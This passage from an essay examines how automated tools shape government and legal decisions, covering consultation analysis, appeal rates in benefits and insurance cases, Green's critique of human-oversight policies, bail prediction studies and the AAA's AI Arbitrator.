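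Consult also had trouble with responses that fitted none of the themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed the label "No Reason Given" because they thought the person had given a reason. The reviewers were partly responsible for the gap. They later realised that many of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list, and they thought they should have trusted that list more. They also added some "Other" labels by mistake, or to record that a response was negative.

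This weakness matters because a response to a consultation can be valuable even if nobody else makes the same point. If 300 people write that clinics should be clean and one nurse describes a dangerous reaction that nobody in government has heard of, her response may be the most useful. A table of common themes would put it last or leave it out. An official who reads only the table is in much the same position as Ana with her single chatbot. She can weigh everything in front of her and would change her mind if she read the nurse's account, but she never sees it.

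Ministers have been keen to use Consult more widely. PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025) quotes one as saying, "No one should be wasting time on something AI can do quicker and better", but his department wanted further evaluation before other departments adopted it. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a later consultation about the water industry, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against each other. The government said in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still examine the themes on a dashboard. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to check fewer responses, but not to stop checking. With fewer checks, officials would be less likely to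 find the nurse's response, and they could not tell from a good average score that they had missed it.

### Letting software draft a group's view

While Consult sorts what people have already written, the Habermas machine writes a statement for a group to agree on. Tessler and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each participant first writes down an opinion. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. Participants rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, which the software revises in response. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants never talk to one another.

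In a large British study, Tessler and colleagues compared these statements with ones written by human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the machine's statements more than 56 per cent of the time, and that these statements made room for dissenting views as well as the majority's. The advantage is modest, since people with no preference would choose the machine's statement about half the time. The figure also measures whether people liked a statement, and someone may like one because it captures her view or because it is smoothly written and vague enough to offend nobody.

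The design leaves people some control because their criticisms change the text. A participant who objects that a draft ignores the cost to small businesses can check whether the next draft mentions it. But the software is designed to win endorsement, and critics dispute that aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal of discussion. Palomo Hernández objects that whoever chooses what the system optimises has already taken a position on what discussion is for. Both criticisms seem fair. If five people disagree about immigration, the most useful result may be a clear account of their differences, and a system that rewards endorsement could obscure those differences.

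In a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues suggest that the machine could instead produce statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". People could then vote on Y or negotiate over it. This would answer part of the criticism, because the participants would still have to settle the disagreement themselves.

*Habermolt* (2026) explores delegating more to AI, through representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It observes that people must still read, write and return as a discussion develops, so their attention limits how many can take part. A busy person might have a say in discussions she would otherwise miss. If she reads the final statement and can send her representative back with an objection, she is still weighing reasons, though fewer than she would have heard by taking part herself. If she approves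 the statement without considering it, the group's statement reflects the software's prediction of what she would accept.

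## Override, review and appeal: whether later human control restores authority

Ruth's agency might admit that its program settles almost every claim she signs, but reply that people can always have mistakes corrected. On that view, an output is only advice as long as someone has the power to change the result.

People can use such a power at three points. Ruth can override the output before it becomes a decision. Once she has signed the decision, a claimant can ask for internal review, in which another official at the same agency looks at the case again. The claimant may then be able to appeal to a court or tribunal that the agency doesn't control.

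### What each kind of correction needs

To correct a machine's result, a person needs the power to change it, enough information to see that it is wrong, time to look, and no penalty for disagreeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from Sterz and colleagues: power to intervene, knowledge, self-control (which a tired overseer may lack) and the motivation to do the job well. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer needs all four, so strong legal power isn't enough if the overseer hasn't read the file.

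An override helps people who would never complain, because Ruth sees every claim. But she lacks the time to use it, and if she has to justify her decision only when she departs from the recommendation, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

An internal reviewer usually has more time and has the claimant's objection. But she works for the same agency, and the rule that binds Ruth may also bind the reviewer. The claimant needs information to write a useful objection. In Australian home care, people who question their funding level often don't know the reasoning behind the score, according to Hindustan Times.

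Tribunal members don't answer to Ruth's manager, so they risk little by disagreeing with the program. An appeal is a much greater burden for the claimant, who may have to find a lawyer and live without the money for months. Some tribunals can replace the agency's decision with their own, while others can only send the case back.

If a tribunal hears new evidence and changes a refusal, people have decided that claim. Another claimant who got the same refusal and didn't appeal is no better off, because nothing in his file could have changed what the official signed. Later control therefore restores human authority only in the cases that reach it. The prospect of review could still make the official more careful with every file, but not by much if hardly anyone asks for it.

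### Why appeals can leave most errors standing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the program wrongly refuses 2,000 claims in a year and officials sign all the refusals. If 2 per cent of the claimants (40 people) appeal and 90 per cent of them win, the tribunal corrects 36 refusals and the other 1,964 stand.

The share of errors that appeals correct is

c = a × s

where a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and s is the share of those who succeed. Here c is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 per cent. A perfect tribunal would correct only four more refusals. To correct half of them at the same success rate, about 56 per cent of the claimants would have to appeal. By comparison, officials who caught just one wrong refusal in ten before signing would correct 200.

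This calculation leaves out appeals that change the rule for everybody. Robodebt's income averaging ended after the government conceded a single Federal Court case in 2019. But an agency can also accept individual losses and keep applying the same rule to everyone else. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard social security appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

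### The nH Predict case and other appeal figures

A lawsuit over American health insurance makes almost the same complaint as the invented example. Private Medicare Advantage plans provide public health insurance, mainly to people aged 65 and over. nH Predict, a program from a UnitedHealth subsidiary, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility or at home after leaving hospital.

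In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and families allege that UnitedHealth used predicted lengths of stay to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They claim more than 90 per cent of the denials people challenge are reversed, but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. They also allege that the company expected staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the prediction, a margin of less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days, and disciplined those who didn't.

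UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps people plan a patient's care and that staff base decisions on Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true, so the percentages remain one side's account.

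The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are better documented. KFF, a health policy research group, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7 per cent of the denials appealed. Insurers therefore overturned about 9.6 per cent of all denials on appeal, far more than the lawsuit's figures imply. But KFF counted every type of treatment that needs advance approval, whether or not the insurer used an algorithm.

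Liao reports that Australia has had 989 requests for review of home-care assessments since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year (*Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). Lyons (2025) reports 7,132 new tribunal cases about the country's disability scheme, the NDIS, in the year to June 2025, up 76 per cent on the year before (*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut*).

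| Decisions | Share challenged | Share changed once challenged |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the lawsuit alleges | About 0.2% of policyholders | Over 90% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 11.7% of denials | 81.7% |
| Australian home care, since November 2025 | Probably under 1% of assessments | 59% of reviews that reached a ruling |
| NDIS tribunal cases, 2024–25 | About 1% of participants | 73% |

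The rows measure slightly different things. The home-care estimate assumes that assessments continued at the 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 a year. The NDIS figure divides the tribunal cases by about 750,000 participants, some of whom may have had no decision worth disputing. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A decision may also change because they supply a new document rather than because the agency made a mistake.

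In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 randomly chosen Medicare Advantage denials from the largest insurers. Reviewers found that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturn four in five of the denials that people appeal, but the random sample also includes denials that nobody appealed. An agency that wants to know how often its decisions are wrong therefore has to check a random sample of them.

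### Sending the case back to the same tool

Even a person who appeals may find that nobody can change the amount of funding. In both Australian home care and the planned disability budgets, the available corrections mostly send the case back to the automated system.

In home care, the formula binds the delegate who approves the funding level. Until mid-2026, an assessor couldn't edit her record once she had finalised it, even to fix an obvious mistake. According to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, training materials told assessors that delegates could return assessments for correction from 29 June, and would see both the original and revised results. This helps someone whose assessor ticked the wrong box, but not someone whose answers are right and whose level is still too low, unless the assessor falsifies an answer. Seeing both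 results may make falsification easier, because staff can tell at once whether a changed answer was enough to raise the level.

In July the government announced another review route. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) describes a plan to let clinical delegates refer a complex case to the department when the result didn't reflect the person's needs. The details were still undecided. Liao reports that the algorithm would still make the final funding decision, so it is unclear what a reviewer could do if the answers were correct but the result was bad. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the route sensible but wanted the government to clarify how people could appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman doubted that it was sufficient, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

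On 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report, the government announced a stronger form of review for some decisions, according to SocialMag. EconoTimes says a route for exceptional circumstances should begin in January 2027. It isn't clear whether this is the finished July plan or an addition to it. Whether it restores human authority will depend on whether a reviewer may set a level different from the formula's.

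The stalled Senate bill would give assessors that power. It would also require decision letters to explain how the department had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment if they thought the algorithm had made a mistake. An explanation could help people decide whether to challenge a result, but those who didn't ask for a reassessment would keep the level they had.

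### The planned limits on disability appeals

The plans for the NDIS went further, because they would also restrict the independent tribunal. Lyons describes a briefing for staff of the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) in November 2025. From mid-2026, an assessor would interview each participant with a tool called I-CAN, and software would turn the answers into a budget, which a director told staff was "not a recommendation". The agency's delegate could accept the assessment behind the budget or ask for another one, but couldn't change the amount.

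A participant who disagreed could ask for a new assessment, and then for an internal review, in which the agency would assess her again with the same tool. After that she could go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which could change a plan itself before the new system. Desmond Lee, a general manager at the agency, said the agency's legal advice was that under the new system the tribunal could only order another assessment, which the agency would have to carry out.

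The NDIA replied that "it is not an automated system", since trained and accredited assessors would conduct the assessments. Lee also told staff that the delegate would be an important quality checker who had to be satisfied with each plan before signing it off. People would take part at both ends of the process, but the agency did not say in its reply what they could change. A delegate who accepts an assessment also accepts whatever amount follows from it, so her approval shows only that she found no fault with the answers.

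Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 participants have budgets that are too low, 60 because of wrong answers and 40 because the formula ignores something about them. Perfect reassessments would correct the 60 but repeat the other 40 results, however many times the tribunal sent them back. A tribunal that could vary budgets itself could correct all 100. Van Toorn (2025), in *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, accepts that automation may work where a disability fits standard categories, but expects the worst mistakes for people whose disabilities are complex or fluctuating. If she is right, reassessment would help those people least.

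Allowing a tribunal to raise individual budgets could favour people who have the stamina to appeal, but so could an appeal that gets them a better assessment. A better compromise would let the tribunal make findings about a person's needs that the next assessor had to accept, although this would not help if the assessment form had no place to record those findings.

The evidence shows only that these limits were planned. In March 2026, People with Disability Australia was still asking the government, in its *Submission on the NDIS Rules* (2026), to publish its legal advice on what the tribunal could do. The organisation also said that the consultation papers gave no details on review rights or replacement assessments. It wanted a replacement assessment to be "a genuine remedy, not a procedural formality" and to involve more than using I-CAN again. Neither this submission nor the staff briefing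 shows that the limits took effect, so the limits should not be cited as the law governing existing NDIS plans.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that an official keep the discretion to depart from the output, and some require her involvement to be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

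1. These policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. The condition protects the public only if people can tell when an output is wrong and correct it.
3. Experiments and field studies suggest that people generally can't do this reliably. They follow bad advice, override good advice and often bring in biases of their own.
4. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
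5. They nevertheless make the algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt tools that the public might otherwise reject, and the blame for errors falls on front-line staff instead of on the agencies and suppliers that chose the tools.

Green concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as a sufficient safeguard. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it.

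The claim about human ability is the easiest to dispute, because it describes a tendency and the evidence since 2022 is mixed. Law students caught most of the mistakes made by the assistant that checked default judgments, and the Dane County judge often departed from the risk score without making significantly more errors. Both had more time or information than many benefits officials. These results count against any general statement that people can't oversee machines, but they don't show that oversight works at an agency that gives its staff neither. They are consistent with Green's demand that each agency test its own arrangement.

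Another reply is that poor oversight is better than none. An official who caught 5 per cent of Robodebt's false debts would have spared thousands of people a demand for money they didn't owe. Green can accept this if the agency would have used the tool anyway. His objection applies when a legislature allows the tool because it was promised oversight. In that case, the right comparison is with a government that never adopted it.

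It is hard to know how often this happens. Chen and colleagues found that people judged algorithmic sentencing fairer when a human reviewed it, even briefly, which supports the idea that oversight reassures the public. The finding doesn't show that officials would have abandoned a program without that reassurance. Governments also want to save money, and Robodebt went ahead without a human checking individual cases.

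Green's alternative depends on institutions that can also fail. In 2022 the Australian Parliament required a framework to protect job seekers who use digital tools, but the employment department hadn't established it more than three years later, IDM reports. Public consultation can also be rushed. In a survey of 213 people by People with Disability Australia, 63 per cent said the papers on the new disability plans had not given them enough time to prepare for the changes. The respondents were not a random sample. Still, a review that few people can follow could legitimise a system in much the way Green fears. His proposal does have the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the agency before anyone loses a payment.

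### Which remedies have been tested

Agencies could try to make the first official's check more effective instead. Researchers have tested some ways to do this, though rarely on benefits officials.

The best-studied remedy is to have people judge a case before they see the output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to make decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Some had to decide first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But participants liked the most effective designs least.

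Deciding before seeing a recommendation can also make people reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. An agency would therefore need to know how accurate its program was to tell whether having officials decide first improved decisions. It would also lose most of the time the program saves, since each official would have to read the whole file.

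Requiring officials to give reasons for agreeing with a recommendation, as well as for departing from it, would remove the penalty on disagreement. The evidence for this requirement is indirect. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them answer for other parts of the task did not have this effect, so what officials must account for seems to matter. If Ruth spent two minutes writing reasons for each of her 200 claims, she would need six hours and 40 minutes, and she could avoid thinking by pasting in the same sentence each time or asking a language model to write one.

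Auditing a random sample of the cases in which officials agreed with the output would take much less work. If 2 per cent of Ruth's agreements are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). At an hour per file, one person could review the sample in about a month. The Medicare audit shows that random checks can find errors nobody appealed, but it didn't test whether checking made staff more careful. Auditors must also compare each case with the law, or they could miss errors like the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments.

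An agency could also plant known errors, as airport security software does when it adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. One reason to do this is that people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a related idea with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the automated aid fail during training checked its advice more afterwards, but this didn't reliably stop people from following false advice.

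If Ruth's agency planted one wrong refusal a day and she signed 15 of the 20 planted in a month, it would know that she wasn't checking most refusals against the file. A planted error also comes close to the test for influence proposed earlier, because it changes the output but not the evidence. The agency would have to make sure no planted refusal reached a claimant, and staff who felt tricked might start rejecting sound recommendations.

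In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or focus on borderline results. The workshops had no comparison group and didn't measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

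Limiting caseloads would give reviewers more time, but that may not be enough. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people without a time limit followed wrong answers about as often as people with 30 seconds. It would also be expensive, because ten minutes for each of Ruth's 200 claims comes to more than 33 hours, and the agency would need about five people to do what now takes her 67 minutes. If 30 of the 200 recommendations were refusals, she could give those ten minutes each, spend 20 seconds on each of the others, and finish in about six hours. She would then have time to read the letters from people about to lose their money, but most mistaken payments would still go through unread.

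## Whether a machine's authority can be justified

Giving Ruth time to read 30 refusals a day makes sense only if her reading improves the decisions. If the program is better at the job than she is, her agency could argue that her checks cost money and add mistakes, so it should let the program decide.

The argument for this view has three premises:

1. People have good reason to follow an authority if they do better by following it than by judging for themselves.
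2. In some tasks, officials do better by following a machine.
3. Better decisions are enough to justify letting the machine decide.

The first is Raz's normal justification thesis. Raz makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, but it seldom applies to officials. The claims Ruth handles are other people's, and they would rather she decided correctly than decided for herself. The main dispute is over whether machines decide better than officials, and whether that is enough to justify the machines' authority.

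### Predicting who will miss court

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) is the best-known evidence that a machine can do better than judges. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants the program ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a hearing. In a simulation, following the program instead of the judges cut missed hearings by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without causing more missed hearings.

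Any comparison of this kind has to account for missing outcomes, because a court learns whether a defendant will return only if a judge releases him. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, and a judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss a hearing. A program trained on those 60 would predict that 20 per cent of such defendants miss hearings. But the judge may have jailed the other 40 because they seemed about to leave the state. If 24 of them would have missed a hearing, the rate for all 100 is 36 per cent, and releasing everyone would lead to many more missed hearings than the program predicted.

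Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the fact that cases reached New York's judges more or less at random, and that some judges released more people than others. Invented numbers show how this helps:

| | Stricter judge | Lenient judge | Program, starting from the lenient judge's releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Missed a hearing | 14 | 18 | 11 |

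The program starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour the court knows, and jails the ten it rates riskiest. If seven of those ten missed a hearing, the program has as many releases as the stricter judge and three fewer missed hearings. This method can't test a program that would release people whom even lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how those people would have behaved, so their headline figures are less secure than the comparison between judges.

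A prediction also covers only part of what a judge must decide. New York law required her to consider whether the defendant would come back, but it didn't specify how likely he had to be to miss a hearing before she could jail him. She might release a riskier man because he would lose his job if jailed. If he then missed his hearing, her choice would count as a mistake in the simulation, though it may have been reasonable. Kleinberg and colleagues saw this problem and showed that the program could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities, but no dataset records everything a judge may properly consider.

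*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) tested New York's bail decisions with a method that allows for differences in judges' aims and information. At least 20 per cent of the judges still made systematic mistakes in predicting who would misbehave. This supports preferring the program to some judges, but not to all of them. A simulation also differs from a working court. In Dane County, always following the risk score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, although that score was much simpler than the New York program. The New York program is also out of date, since the state ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies in 2020.

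A good program can probably predict missed hearings better than many judges. That is a reason to follow its predictions, while leaving the judge to decide how much risk justifies jail.

### Judges who disagree with one another

Machines might also do better because judges are inconsistent. In a 1974 study by Partridge and Eldridge, 50 federal judges proposed sentences after reading the same 20 case files. For one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Disagreement in real cases can be just as wide. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one immigration judge and 88 per cent before another.

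How often judges disagree sets a minimum for how often they are wrong. If a yes-or-no case has one right answer and two judges disagree about it, one of them must be wrong. Two judges who disagree in 30 per cent of such cases are therefore wrong at least 15 per cent of the time on average. A machine that always gives the same answer to the same file avoids this inconsistency, but it could still be consistently wrong.

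In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether a language model would follow the law more closely than judges. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. Posner and Saran could not make the model behave more like the judges by changing its instructions.

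In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a newer experiment on choice of law, the question of which state's rules apply when, for example, two drivers from Kansas crash in Nebraska. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covered the lecture. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

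Part of this contrast may come from the design of such experiments, since running one model many times is like asking one judge the same question many times, while a group of judges brings many different views. But that can't explain why only the judges made legal errors. The models did better on this narrow task, where the facts were already settled and the arguments written out.

Posner is less sure that following the rules so strictly is a virtue. Law students in similar studies also applied the law rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In the war crimes case, the defendant's likeable qualities had no bearing on the legal issue, so the students were arguably right to ignore them. Posner's question has more force where the law lets a judge consider such things. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) similarly argues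 that AI suits the many cases that settled rules can decide, such as whether a claim arrived too late, but not those that depend on a clash of values.

The standard for doing better may also change as courts adopt machines. According to a review on Jotwell, Re and Solow-Niederman contrast "equitable justice", in which a judge uses discretion to fit the individual case, with "codified justice", which applies standard procedures to everyone. They argue that the law's values change with its technology. If courts that use software come to value uniformity more, the software will look better partly because their standard has changed.

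### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

If a program decides better than a judge, Raz's thesis implies that the judge has a reason to follow it. But the defendant is the one who goes to jail, and he can still ask why he should accept a decision made this way.

A defendant might ask for reasons he can contest. Posner doubts that a language model can supply them, because the reasons it writes may not be what produced its answer. But people have the same problem. Posner also describes a gap between how judges justify their decisions in public and how they reach them, and an appeal court tests the written argument, whatever the judge's motives were. A program has an advantage when the dispute is about a fact. If the defendant proves that one of his missed hearings was a clerk's error, the court can correct the entry and recalculate the score, while a judge may struggle to ignore something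 she has already taken into account.

But as in Australian home care, a defendant who accepts the facts and objects to the rule needs someone with the power to accept his argument, because correcting the entries doesn't help him.

He might also want someone to answer for the decision. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, 2022) argues that for some legal questions, how a court reached its answer and whom the public can hold to account may matter more than the answer. One reply is that open automation can make responsibility clearer, because the minister who approved the program would have to defend it.

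Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, takes this reply further. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of which they classed as high-impact. Caputo thinks AI could help outsiders understand official decisions and see who is responsible for them. Under Caputo's proposal, each agency would keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of every system it uses, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. This seems a good way to handle faults that affect thousands of people. It offers less to someone with unusual circumstances, because a system can pass its audit and still be wrong about that person.

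### Permission from the public

Someone who could manage a town's money better than its elected council would still have no right to take over the accounts. Lazar (2024) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that power needs proper authority and legitimate procedures as well as good results. Members of a political community must be able to tell whether those with power over them meet these standards. Officials who use software to make decisions therefore owe an explanation to the whole community, not just to the person affected.

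A legislature can answer part of this objection by openly authorising a program to decide, as some Australian statutes do. Danaher (2016) raises a harder problem in *The Threat of Algocracy*. If people can't follow how a system reaches its decisions, they can't take a meaningful part in them, however accurate they are. A natural reply is that parliaments legitimately let central banks set interest rates, even though few voters understand how they do it. The comparison is fair only if independent experts can examine the system and criticise it in public. Economists can do that with a central bank, but the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

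If a supplier changes a model after the legislature has approved it, officials may begin applying a rule that nobody with democratic authority has seen. Caputo proposes a legal test for whether an update amounts to changing the rule. If it does, the agency would have to repeat the required procedures. Ruth's agency would need such a test even if its program became more accurate, because a small average improvement could come with a large change for one group of claimants.

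### A right to a human decision

Some people would object even to an accurate, well-explained and lawfully authorised machine, because they think everyone is entitled to have a person decide. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy, taking part in the decision and receiving reasons, and concludes that none of them supports it in general. Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

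Insisting that a human make the decision can do serious harm. If the New York estimates were right, judges jailed a great many people who could have waited at home without any increase in missed hearings. It would be hard to justify their time in jail to them on the grounds that a person had made the decision.

Ehrlich offers a better reason to keep a human judge, which is conscience. By this he means the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way to avoid it. For example, a judge might find an ambiguity in a statute or distinguish a precedent that would otherwise force a cruel outcome. Ehrlich rates AI highly on accuracy, impartiality and speed, but says it has no conscience.

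He also admits that this kind of resistance makes the law less predictable, and that judges resist unevenly and often disguise it as interpretation. A legislature could instead write exceptions into the rules, which would at least apply to everyone, but legislators can't foresee every case in which a rule will go badly wrong. Someone has to be able to notice such a case when it arises.

This supports a narrower right than Huq's opponents want. A person has a strong claim to a human decision when the law allows more than one outcome, and a weak claim when the result depends on arithmetic or on a fact a machine can measure better. Posner would keep people for the closest cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If a case could go either way, a machine has no advantage in accuracy, so it makes sense to choose the decision-maker who can be held accountable.

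### Open and hidden authority

An official who secretly lets a program decide can't rely on most of these replies. Her results may be excellent, but a defendant can't contest a rule he doesn't know about, and voters can't approve it. When she answers for the decision, she will also be giving reasons she never weighed.

Judges differ in how open they are about using AI. One federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing a trampoline in the ground counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and wrote in his opinion that he wanted people to know he had. The question did not determine the outcome. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most federal judges now use AI in some way, while The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that courts' use of it mostly goes unnoticed.

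Ehrlich suggests a more open procedure, based on the practice of an appeal court in Riverside, California. In every appeal, that court already sends both sides a tentative opinion a month or two before the hearing. A court could say that AI had drafted the opinion and ask the lawyers what it got wrong. They would then be arguing against the reasoning that might decide the case. But a judge might still not test the draft, because, as Ehrlich warns, the heavy workload that makes AI attractive to courts can also leave judges too little time to check its work.

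### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs perhaps the most open system of this kind. In arbitration, the two sides in a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. In November 2025 the association launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, and has since added commercial disputes. It trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

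Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its published description of the process, a case goes through these steps:

1. One side files a claim and pays $2,500. The other has ten business days to agree to use the system.
2. Each side submits its arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct or comment on the summaries.
3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list. A party can object on grounds such as bias.
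4. The arbitrator reviews the case summaries with the parties' comments. She can edit the AI's list of key issues and give feedback on its analysis of them.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it.

The award is normally due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments. After that, the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

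Under the rules, both parties consent to having the AI "make a preliminary decision". The American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator* says that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". These statements are compatible because the human arbitrator has full power to reach a different result. But, as with a judge who is given a machine's draft, her power to rewrite it doesn't show that she tests it.

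The parties have little chance of finding out. They see the summaries, but not the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, and under the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in court. The law firm Travers Smith thought parties would be interested to know in each case whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The association could show them the draft after the award, so they could at least see what the arbitrator had changed.

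There is little evidence yet of how the system performs. It had issued no awards as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association says the system resolves disputes 20 to 25 per cent faster and cuts costs by at least 35 per cent. But the association had already published the same figures in October 2025, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, where it attributed them to "early testing" before the launch. The figures don't show whether arbitrators change the drafts or whether the awards are right.

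Consent still answers much of the objection to machine authority here. Two building firms that disagree about an invoice could agree to settle it by tossing a coin, because the money is theirs. They don't need a legislature's permission, and they can give up any right to a human decision. Either firm can also refuse the AI and have an ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for one. Their consent is less complete when it comes to human review, because they agree to have a person review the result but can't check how seriously the reviewer takes the task.

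An arbitrator who uses AI secretly does so without the parties' consent. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute. A federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether such use would invalidate the award. Courts can set aside awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), law professor David Horton said he doubts an invented citation alone would be enough. People who choose arbitration therefore give up much of the protection of an appeal, which makes it more important that they know how the arbitrator reached her decision.

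### When people can't refuse

Consent is weaker when one side needs the agreement more than the other does. The association expects to extend the AI Arbitrator to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government, and parties can agree to use it before any dispute arises. If a company put that agreement in its employment contract, a new worker might be able to refuse it only by turning down the job.

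A defendant awaiting sentence can't take his case elsewhere. A court could let him choose between a judge and a program. But if he were in jail, and the judge could see him in four months while the program could sentence him today, he would have a strong reason to choose the program whatever he thought of it. A benefits claimant who couldn't pay the rent would be under similar pressure.

Crime victims also have an interest in whether a sentence is too light, and taxpayers in whether a benefits claim is genuine. A defendant or claimant can't consent for victims or taxpayers, so the legislature has to give the permission that the parties give in arbitration.

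Disclosure is much easier than consent. A court can tell a defendant that it used a program, and Wisconsin already requires warnings about COMPAS in sentencing reports. But a person who can't refuse the program or contest its result gains little from knowing it was used.

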